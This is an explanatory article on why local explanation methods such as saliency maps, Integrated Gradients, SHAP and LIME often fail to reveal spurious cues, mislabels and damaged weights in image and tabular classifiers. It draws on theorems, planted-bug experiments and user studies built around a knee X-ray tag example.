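# Limits of local explanations for finding bugs and biases in machine-learning models

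## Local explanations and the bugs they are used to find

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input. For an image classifier, it is often a heat map over the pixels, and for a text classifier, a list of words with scores. People debug models by using these explanations to see what a model seems to have relied on and judging whether it should have. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) described explanations of trained models as the de facto debugging tools, but argued that the evidence did not yet justify that status.

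*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) opens with an imaginary case. An engineer who works on models that detect knee arthritis in X-rays receives a trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which a hospital is about to deploy. She does not know that the network relies on a tag the hospital puts on its X-rays. Could she find this out from explanations of the network's outputs? The case resembles real ones, such as a hip-fracture detector, also mentioned in the paper, that turned out to base its decisions on the type of scanner.

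### How the main methods work

Most methods return a feature attribution, which is a score for each pixel, word or table column. The simplest attribution is the gradient. If f(x) is the network's arthritis score on an X-ray x, and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, the gradient gives that pixel the score ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this method to image networks. One backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, and the size of each derivative sets that pixel's brightness in a "saliency map". A pixel is bright in the map if a small change to it would move the score a lot. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at".

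That description claims too much, because an input can contribute to the output even when small changes to it have no effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a one-variable example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their function f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat there. Something similar could happen to the engineer. If the tag has already pushed the arthritis score to its ceiling, making the tag slightly brighter or dimmer doesn't change the score, and the saliency map may leave the tag dark.

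Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, for images usually an all-black picture. It fades the baseline into the input along a straight line, averages the gradient over the way, and multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives x the full credit of 1. The scores over all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They report that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough in practice to approximate the integral. The scores depend on the baseline. For example, a pixel that is black in the X-ray scores zero against a black baseline, whatever its role in the prediction, because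 the factor in front of the integral is the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero.

SHAP measures contributions against an average instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's mean prediction, which is the best guess for an input about which one knows nothing. Then they reveal the input's features one at a time and record how far each moves the expected prediction. The amounts depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. With M features, and v(S) for the expected prediction once the features in the set S are known, feature i receives

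φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The scores bridge the gap between the mean prediction and the actual one. For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to something familiar: a feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average. For other models the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software approximates the sum, often by treating the features as independent. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature scores in this way, only the Shapley values (the game-theory quantity in the formula) meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

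SHAP's uniqueness under those conditions does not make it the right method, since other conditions favour other methods. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because the smaller value sets the output. SHAP, which averages over orders, gives each variable half. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the whole family of methods and conclude that each one builds in a choice of reference, path or perturbation that its users rarely see. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

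LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats the model as a black box, so it needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. They make many copies of the image with random patches greyed out and run the model on each copy. They then fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches remain, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model uses only a few patches, for instance ten, so that a person can understand it. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between the original model f and g, πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to the original image x, and Ω penalises complexity.

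To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained product-review classifiers that could use at most ten words from any one review, so they knew which words LIME should identify. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. They also cautioned that a feature that matters near one input may not matter to the model overall, and vice versa.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. The rule is a condition that is locally "sufficient" for the prediction, meaning that as long as it holds, changing the other features almost never changes the output. For a tagged X-ray, the rule might be "if this corner patch is present, the answer is arthritis", which would be very helpful to the engineer. In the paper's user study, people given such rules predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people given linear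 explanations. The drawback is computing time. The Alan Turing Institute notes that checking a rule's precision takes extensive sampling, and that numerical features first have to be put into bins.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) puts several of these methods into one general form. For a yes-or-no classifier f, a local explanation at x is a pair (R, g), where R is a region of inputs that contains x and g is a simple classifier that should agree with f inside R. With Anchors on numerical data, R is a box and g gives the same answer everywhere in it. With gradients, R is a small ball around x and g is linear. LIME takes much the same form after it converts the input into patches that are present or absent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that SHAP does not fit, because it is unclear what region a set of Shapley values describes. Integrated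 Gradients also seems to fit poorly, since its path begins at a black image far from any X-ray.

A local explanation (R, g) trades accuracy against coverage. Its local loss is the probability that f and g disagree on a random input from R. If R is the single point x, the loss is zero, but the explanation only repeats the model's output for x. As R grows to include all inputs, g has to stand in for f everywhere. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure the size of R by its local mass, the probability that a random input falls inside it. An explanation with a tiny local mass can be perfectly accurate and still apply to almost none of the hospital's X-rays.

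### Bugs and biases

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a model bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. It sorts bugs into three types by source. Data bugs come from the training set. For example, if every bird in it appears against blue sky, the model can learn to identify birds by the blue sky. Wrong labels and the hospital tag are also data bugs. Bugs in the model itself are faults in its parameters, as when a coding mistake resets some of a trained network's weights to their starting values. Test-time bugs arise when the input differs from what the model learned on, for instance because a second clinic processes its X-rays differently. In most experiments on whether explanations reveal bugs, researchers plant one of these faults on purpose.

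Researchers define "bug" differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, found that some use it for a programming error and others for a particularly damaging or inexplicable mistake on test data. Adebayo's thesis defines a bug numerically, as a prediction that misses the true value by at least some tolerance. With a tolerance of $10,000, an estimate of $50,000 for a $100,000 house is a bug. By that test, the knee model has no bug on any X-ray it classifies correctly, even if it relied entirely on the tag. The 2020 definition suits this case better because it also covers the faulty association, which will cause errors once the model is used on X-rays without tags.

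"Bias" is an even looser term. It can refer to a spurious cue, which is an input property, such as the tag, that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Judging whether a connection is meaningful takes domain expertise, as Adebayo and colleagues say, and software cannot do it. In discussions of fairness, bias usually refers to an unequal outcome between groups, such as more missed diagnoses among women than among men. Adebayo cites models trained on clinical notes that still performed differently across racial groups after researchers had removed the markers of race.

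A mismeasured label is a different kind of fault. Suppose the hospital wants to know who has arthritis, but its records show who was diagnosed with it. If some patients see a doctor less often, the label undercounts their disease, and a model that reproduces the labels perfectly reproduces the undercount. One of these faults can contribute to another. When Adebayo flipped labels in six datasets, the calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest in all six. But detecting each fault takes different evidence. A tag is visible in a single X-ray, a difference in error rates exists only across many patients, and a wrong label is in the hospital's records rather than in the X-ray.

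### The wolf and the snow

The demonstration that did most to make local explanations look like debugging tools came from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception, Google's pre-trained image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

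They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

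The result is striking, but the experiment's design favoured the method. No comparison group took a second look without explanations. Both mistakes suggested that the background mattered, and 12 students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. Snow is also easy to see and name. The story has since changed in the retelling. Adebayo's thesis, which calls the example "celebrated", describes a deep network that used snow to detect huskies, but the original was a small regression that used it to detect wolves. The thesis also reports that many new methods soon followed, with a review counting about 46 for images alone.

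A less famous experiment in the same paper is better evidence, because nobody planted the bug. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94.0 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy on web pages about the same two subjects was 57.3 per cent. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such features, scored 88.6 per cent on the newsgroup test and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two versions mostly picked the second, which generalised better despite its lower test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues add that many researchers had published classifiers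 with this flaw without realising it.

### Four debugging tasks

"Finding a bug" covers at least four tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. All four come before any repair, which some researchers also count as part of debugging.

The engineer's own problem is noticing a fault. She does not suspect tags, so an explanation must first show her the tag, and she must then recognise it as wrong. The newsgroup case shows that this can happen.

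Confirming a suspected fault is easier. If a colleague has warned her about tags, she can choose X-rays that carry one and compute attributions for the arthritis class, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend for visible cues. She can also run a counterfactual test, which requires no explanation method but does require her to suspect a particular property already. The test changes that property of an input, holds the rest fixed and measures how the output changes. Here she would paste the tag into untagged X-rays that the model classifies as healthy and count how many switch to arthritis.

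Someone looking for the cause of a bug starts from a known error, such as a healthy patient whom the model labelled arthritic. A heat map that highlights a tag in the image narrows the search considerably. She still has to find out why the tag and the disease occurred together in the training data, which may be because of how one ward stored its files.

Ruling faults out is the hardest of the four, and it is what a hospital wants before deployment. Although one explanation can be enough to expose the tag, no single explanation can establish that the model ignores tags everywhere. A global explanation, which summarises the model's behaviour over its whole input distribution, for example as a short list of rules, has the right scope for such a claim. But Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that for complex models these summaries tend to omit the details that would reveal less obvious bugs,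 while reading a local explanation for every example takes too much effort for most people. In practice, the engineer will read a few dozen local explanations and extrapolate. How far she can justifiably extrapolate depends on which X-rays she read and on their coverage, the share of the relevant cases they represent.

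## What a feature attribution does and does not imply

People who debug with feature attributions usually infer that a model depends on a feature with a high score, such as the tag on a knee X-ray, and does not depend on one with a score near zero. Liu and colleagues (2021) reasoned this way when they computed Shapley values for the eligibility criteria of cancer-drug trials. They concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how much a treatment improves survival. Such a conclusion could affect who gets into a trial.

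Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, attribution scores alone do not reliably show whether a model's output depends on a feature. Here, the output depends on a feature if a small change to the feature would change the output.

### A negative score for a feature that raises the output

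Two properties define the family. One is completeness, already familiar from Integrated Gradients. In a form that also covers SHAP, it requires the feature scores φⱼ to satisfy

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline distribution

The baseline is usually a single input for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP. The other property is linearity. When features do not interact, so that the model is a sum of one-variable functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), feature j must receive the score it would receive if fⱼ were the whole model. Plain gradients and LIME lack these two properties, which developers often cite as reasons to trust a method.

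A model with one feature, f(x) = x² − x, is enough to show the problem. Its output at x = 1, the point being explained, is 0. The baseline is either √0.6 or −√0.6 (about ±0.77), with equal probability. Over the baseline, x² is always 0.6 and x averages zero, so the average output is 0.6. SHAP therefore gives x a score of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Any other complete method gives the same score, because x is the only feature and must account for the whole difference.

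The score of −0.6 correctly compares the output at x = 1 with the average output at two distant points, but the debugger wanted to know what happens when x moves away from 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. A debugger who sees −0.6 will probably conclude that raising x would lower the output.

Small changes to the function produce the other errors. With f(x) = 2.5x² − x, the output at x = 1 and the baseline average are both 1.5, so the score is zero although the slope is 4. With f(x) = 0.5x² − x, the score is −0.8 although the slope is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such cases are common in the simple family of models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines like the one above, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 per cent of models. With n = 2 and this exact baseline, this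 happens whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, or about 30 per cent of the time.

### Why no reading of the scores beats guessing

The theorem turns the engineer's problem into a statistical test. She wants to know whether the model's output stays constant when a pixel in the tag changes within some small range, or whether it changes in some particular way. She sees the attribution and nothing else, and answers "depends" or "does not depend", perhaps with the help of a coin. Her specificity is the chance that she correctly answers "does not depend" when the output stays constant. Her sensitivity is the chance that she correctly answers "depends" when it changes. Both are worst cases, that is, the lowest chance over all the models in question. For any complete and linear method,

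specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing reaches this bound. Flipping a fair coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "depends" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So no rule for interpreting the scores has a better guarantee than guessing without them.

The theorem requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the small range that the engineer is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside the range is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich, meaning that it contains models that behave in any way she might ask about inside the range and continue as straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately sized neural networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, satisfy this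 because they can reproduce any function made of straight-line pieces. Linear models are not rich enough, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

The proof constructs two models with the same scores. One is flat near the input and the other rises. Outside the range, each continues as a straight line whose slope can be chosen freely. By completeness, the feature's score is f(x) − E[f(X)]. Changing the outside slope doesn't affect f(x) but changes the baseline average, so one can pick slopes that give both models the same score, for instance zero. Linearity extends the construction to one feature among many. The engineer sees identical scores for both models, so she answers "depends" with the same probability q for each. She is right about the rising model with probability q and the flat one with probability 1 − q, so her specificity and sensitivity add to at most 1.

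The quadratic example already contains such a pair. Both 2.5x² − x and its negative, x − 2.5x², score zero at x = 1, but the first has slope 4 there and the second has slope −4. Any summary of a model will be the same for some pairs of different models, but the theorem is damaging because the models can differ in exactly the respect she is asking about. The construction also works in reverse, so two models that behave identically near the input can receive very different scores.

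The theorem may matter less to the engineer in practice, because it describes the worst case over models, and training may rarely produce such models. It also concerns the attribution of one input at a time, whereas she can read maps for many X-rays and look at the predictions as well. The gradient is an exception to the theorem when the range is small enough, since it then separates sensitive from insensitive models perfectly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail even over a small range, because their scores still depend on what the model does at the distant baseline. But the exception for the gradient is of little use to the engineer, because a tag that appears or disappears is a large change.

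The theorem concerns what SHAP scores fail to reveal even though they satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does argue for an incompatibility of that kind, in which no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete.

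### Scores from trained networks

To see whether ordinary training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, using a different random seed each time. Five datasets were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The other three contained images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). To measure how the networks actually behaved, they drew 20 test examples from each dataset. They made 20 copies of an example, changing only one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy.

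They asked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, which matters to someone who wants to change a decision, such as a loan applicant. They also asked whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, varying more than in 80 per cent of comparable cases, which matters for detecting spurious cues. They counted a score above some threshold as a "yes", ignoring its sign when testing for sensitivity. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so they tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. On this plot, called a ROC curve, a perfect test reaches the top left corner and guessing produces the diagonal.

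SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On some tables, simpler methods did much better than chance. These were gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They failed on other tables, and users could not tell in advance which case applied. On images, every method was close to chance. The researchers suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

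The results on tabular data fit the theory and are hard to dismiss. The image results are weaker evidence about the hospital's tag. Those experiments treated each pixel as a feature, sampled ten pixels at a time, and changed each by at most a tenth of its range. A tag covers many pixels and is either present or absent, so a method could fail on single pixels and still highlight the tag. Testing whether it does requires a network with a known fault.

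### Networks with planted bugs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo and colleagues, tested about fifteen attribution methods on networks with planted bugs. It grew out of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which Adebayo also led, with a partly different team. One check in the 2018 paper replaced a trained network's weights with random ones to see whether the heat map changed. If the map stays the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned. The 2020 paper used randomized weights as one of its four planted bugs and added a user study.

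**Spurious background.** The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small image network to tell birds from dogs. It classified empty backgrounds with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background. They scored each heat map by comparing it with a mask that put all importance on the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08, and random noise scored almost zero. With a more lenient mask, weighted by the attribution map of the empty background, all methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. These high scores are weaker evidence of accuracy because the lenient mask is partly an attribution map. Even so, most methods highlighted the background.

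This is consistent with the theorem, which allows attributions to succeed on particular networks. The bug was also about as easy to detect as a spurious cue can be, because it filled the whole image around the animal and the researchers, unlike the engineer, knew where to look.

**Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. They then compared two heat maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with its correct label and the other from a network trained with the wrong one. The maps were very similar for every method, with SSIM scores from 0.73 to 0.99. An attribution shows which pixels moved a class score, and a dog's face can presumably do that even if the picture is labelled "bird". In a small side experiment, a method that estimates each training example's influence on the network did better. For 50 mislabelled examples, the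 researchers had to check 11 per cent of the training set on average, though they cautioned that this needed much more testing.

The researchers took VGG-16, a standard network pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the top. The top layers turn detected shapes and textures into an answer, so the network's output quickly became useless. Yet the heat maps from several methods hardly changed, including those from Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

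All of these methods work backwards through the network as the gradient does, but they alter the calculation on the way. For example, Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each ReLU unit. Sixt and colleagues proved in 2019 that, with enough layers, the altered calculation converges to a rank-1 matrix. This means that whatever enters at the top layer, the same pattern comes out at the bottom, and only its strength changes. The resulting picture may still trace the outline of a dog in the image well enough to look like a good explanation, but it would not reveal that the network's top layer was damaged.

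**Unfamiliar inputs.** The last bug was a mismatch between the model and its inputs. The researchers compared heat maps for Fashion-MNIST clothing images from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on something else. Many looked alike. For plain gradients, the maps from the clothing network and from a network trained on handwritten digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but the correlation between their rankings of pixels by importance was 0.001. A person looking at such maps could easily take the digit network's map for a sensible explanation of a shoe.

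### Whether people notice

In the user study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use these maps to judge a model. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, over 80 per cent of whom reported experience with machine learning. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells image classifiers, and assessed models that sort dogs into ten breeds. They saw the photographs, the predictions and heat maps made with gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

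The five conditions were a sound model, a model that had learned to recognise each breed by a background (such as a canyon for beagles), a model trained on random labels, a model with a reset top layer, and a sound model applied to breeds that were not in its training data. The table gives the median ratings for three of them.

| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
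| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels or a reset layer and the model applied to unfamiliar breeds. But the reasons they gave were overwhelmingly about the predictions. They could see without a heat map that the model had called a pug a beagle.

The background model was the real test of the maps because the researchers showed it photographs with the backgrounds it had learned, so its predictions should have looked right. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some recommended the model for sale. With Integrated Gradients, the background model's mean rating was 3.05, slightly above the sound model's 2.81. The difference may be noise, but it is not evidence that participants detected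 the flaw.

The setting limits what we can infer from this study about the hospital. Most people know what a pug looks like, so the predictions were easy to check, and the researchers doubt that people would rely on them as heavily in an unfamiliar field. Someone who cannot read a knee X-ray would have to rely more on the map. The study cannot show whether that would make her better at finding the tag or only more trusting.

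### Removing a feature that cannot be removed

Some misleading scores come from the way a method simulates the absence of a feature. LIME, for example, greys out patches of an image. These patches are supposed to carry no information, but the network has rarely if ever seen photographs with grey patches and may react to them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

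Researchers blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran them through a ResNet-50. As the number of black squares grew, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". One photograph of a flatworm was classified as a crossword puzzle, which a picture covered in black squares somewhat resembles. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image gone, they were mostly unrelated to the subject.

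This matters for debugging because LIME calculates its scores from such outputs. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours and checked how much the top-ranked patches agreed between colours. For the ResNet, they agreed barely more than random explanations would. The researchers also removed each explanation's top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. The ResNet's own explanations did no better than random ones. This is partly because the test also blacks out patches and so has the same bias. The engineer therefore could not use this test to find out whether her heat maps were any good.

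One way to reduce the bias is to use a vision transformer, another type of image network, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set, so a patch can be left out instead of painted over. With patches left out, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class, and its LIME explanations did clearly better than random ones in the removal test. They also agreed perfectly across fill colours, but only because no patches were filled. For a ResNet, retraining with half the patches blacked out at random helped considerably. But the engineer would then be explaining a retrained network, which may not have the same bugs as the one the hospital plans to use.

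In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) propose a correction that requires less computation. Their motivating example is a brain-scan classifier that switches from "tumour" to "healthy" when they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour remains visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores z linearly, to Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the network's original prediction for the complete input. Because the severity of the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking.

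In tests on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, masking shifted the overall frequencies of the predicted classes, and MCal often reduced this shift more than retraining or changing the network's architecture did. XGBoost, a widely used method for tables, has a built-in way of handling missing values, but it made the shift worse on two of the three tabular datasets. On brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP picked out did more to sustain the original prediction on their own after MCal had corrected the model.

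MCal's objective is a weakness for debugging because it rewards agreement with the original prediction even when the masked patches contained the evidence for it and the prediction should change. A single linear adjustment of the class scores can do little to hide the role of one particular patch, but lower bias on average does not show that the explanation of a given X-ray is right. The attribution scores also describe the corrected model, so they apply fully only if the hospital deploys the correction too. Sridhar and colleagues add that MCal needs the raw class scores, which some commercial services do not provide, and that it does not correct any other kind of bias.

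For tabular data, SHAP also needs a definition of a missing feature. It can replace the missing value with values from other rows, which may create impossible patients, such as a six-year-old with a 40-year work history. Or it can average only over rows that match the known values. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. If x₁ is 1 and its average is 0, using values from other rows gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Averaging over matching rows gives each a score of one half, because knowing either value reveals the other. Someone debugging the model could then spend days investigating x₂, even though the model doesn't use it.

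These distortions all arise by accident, but people can also manipulate explanations on purpose. They can produce almost any heat map they want while barely changing the predictions.

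## Cues that are missing from the inspected examples or cannot be highlighted

Even an accurate heat map that nobody has manipulated can only colour the pixels of the image it explains. That is a problem for two kinds of cue. An absent cue appears in none of the inputs that the debugger inspects. If the engineer reads maps for fifty knee X-rays and none of them carries a hospital tag, no map can show a bright tag, even if the network answers "arthritis" whenever a tag is present. (How often a sample of fifty would miss a rare tag is a separate, statistical matter.)

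Some cues have no specific location because they are properties of the whole image or a large part of it, such as blur, texture, image quality or overall style. Suppose that one clinic treats more severe arthritis cases and has an old scanner that produces slightly blurred images. Blur then predicts arthritis, but it is present throughout the image. An attribution can show where a network found its evidence, but not which property of those pixels the network used.

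A measure from Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, makes this difficulty exact. If sᵢ is the score of pixel i, and F is the set of pixels that contain the cue, the share of the attribution that falls on the cue is

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

For a network that relies only on the cue, a correct map should score close to 1. But if the cue covers the whole image, F contains every pixel and every map, including random noise, scores exactly 1, so all maps count as equally correct and none is useful.

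### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In the 2022 paper that describes the engineer, Adebayo and colleagues also tested how likely she would be to succeed. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (five classes, 12,282 training images), to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray (five grades, 5,778 training images) and to recognise ten dog breeds. In each case they added a cue to the training images of a single class, either a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

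To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they calculated a "spurious score". They took images without the cue that the network had assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the marked class:

spurious score = P(the model predicts the marked class once the cue is added, given that it predicted another class before)

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and all classes. The score is the result of a counterfactual test run over many images.

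They then compared heat maps using SSIM, the structural similarity index, in three ways. The known-cue measure takes images that contain the cue and compares the spurious network's map with an ideal map that marks only the cue, so a high score is good. The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the cue and compares the spurious network's map with a normal network's map. A high score is bad, because the engineer would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the cue, where a high score means that the engineer would have as much reason to suspect the normal network as the spurious one. As a rule of thumb, they call similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

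| Method | Known cue (tag) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Known cue (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

When the tag was in the picture, all four methods marked it fairly well. Guided Backpropagation did best, but its maps barely change when researchers randomise a network's top layers. It may have done well because it traces sharp edges, and a printed tag has many.

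A bright tag in an explanation map is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks' maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, although these networks ignored the tag. On dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than those of networks that relied on the tag (0.71). An engineer who sees a bright tag should use a counterfactual test to check whether the network relies on it.

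The methods mostly missed the blur even when it was present, with a known-cue score of at most 0.35 on each of the three tasks. The blur was in the background, so a correct map would have highlighted the background, but the methods failed to produce one. A better map might not have helped much, because someone who sees a highlighted background will probably look for a suspicious object in it rather than wonder whether it is out of focus.

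### Concepts and training examples

The same experiment covered two types of explanation that do not score pixels. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images using the activations in one of the network's hidden layers. The classifier's weights give a direction in that layer, and TCAV checks how the class score changes when the activations move in that direction. TCAV describes a class rather than a single prediction, but it can also miss a cue, because it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

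For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When Adebayo and colleagues included the spurious cue among the concepts, TCAV could indicate that a network relied on the tag or the stripe, but it struggled with the blur. With only the clinical concepts, a statistical test at the 5 per cent level found no difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the cues. This does not prove that there was no difference, but it gives an engineer no reason to suspect a problem.

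ACE, a related method, cuts images into segments and uses these as candidate concepts, so the user does not have to name any. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. Automatic discovery therefore has the same limitation as a heat map, because it can only identify properties that form a distinct patch.

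The other type of explanation ranks training examples by influence. It estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if the network were retrained without a given training image. When the network relied on the tag and the test image was tagged, the top of the ranking contained more tagged training images. This helps if the engineer starts from a tagged X-ray and notices what the top-ranked images have in common.

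A standard quality measure for such rankings could mislead her, though, because it can improve when the network is faulty. The identical class metric counts how many of the top-ranked images share the test image's true class. Because the planted tag occurs in only one class, a network that relies on it can group that class's images more neatly. On the knee X-rays, the metric improved for the networks with planted cues.

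### Differences that a statistic finds and a person may not

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that feature attributions give no sign of an unknown tag when the inspected images lack it, but their cause-for-concern scores do not fit this conclusion very well. By their definition, it requires high similarity. In the tag experiments, however, gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, mostly within the range they call weak. Taken literally, these scores mean that the spurious network's maps look different even on clean X-rays, which is the sign an engineer would need. They also fault the methods for scoring lower here than on the false-alarm measure, although a low cause-for-concern score is supposed to be good. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, fits the conclusion.

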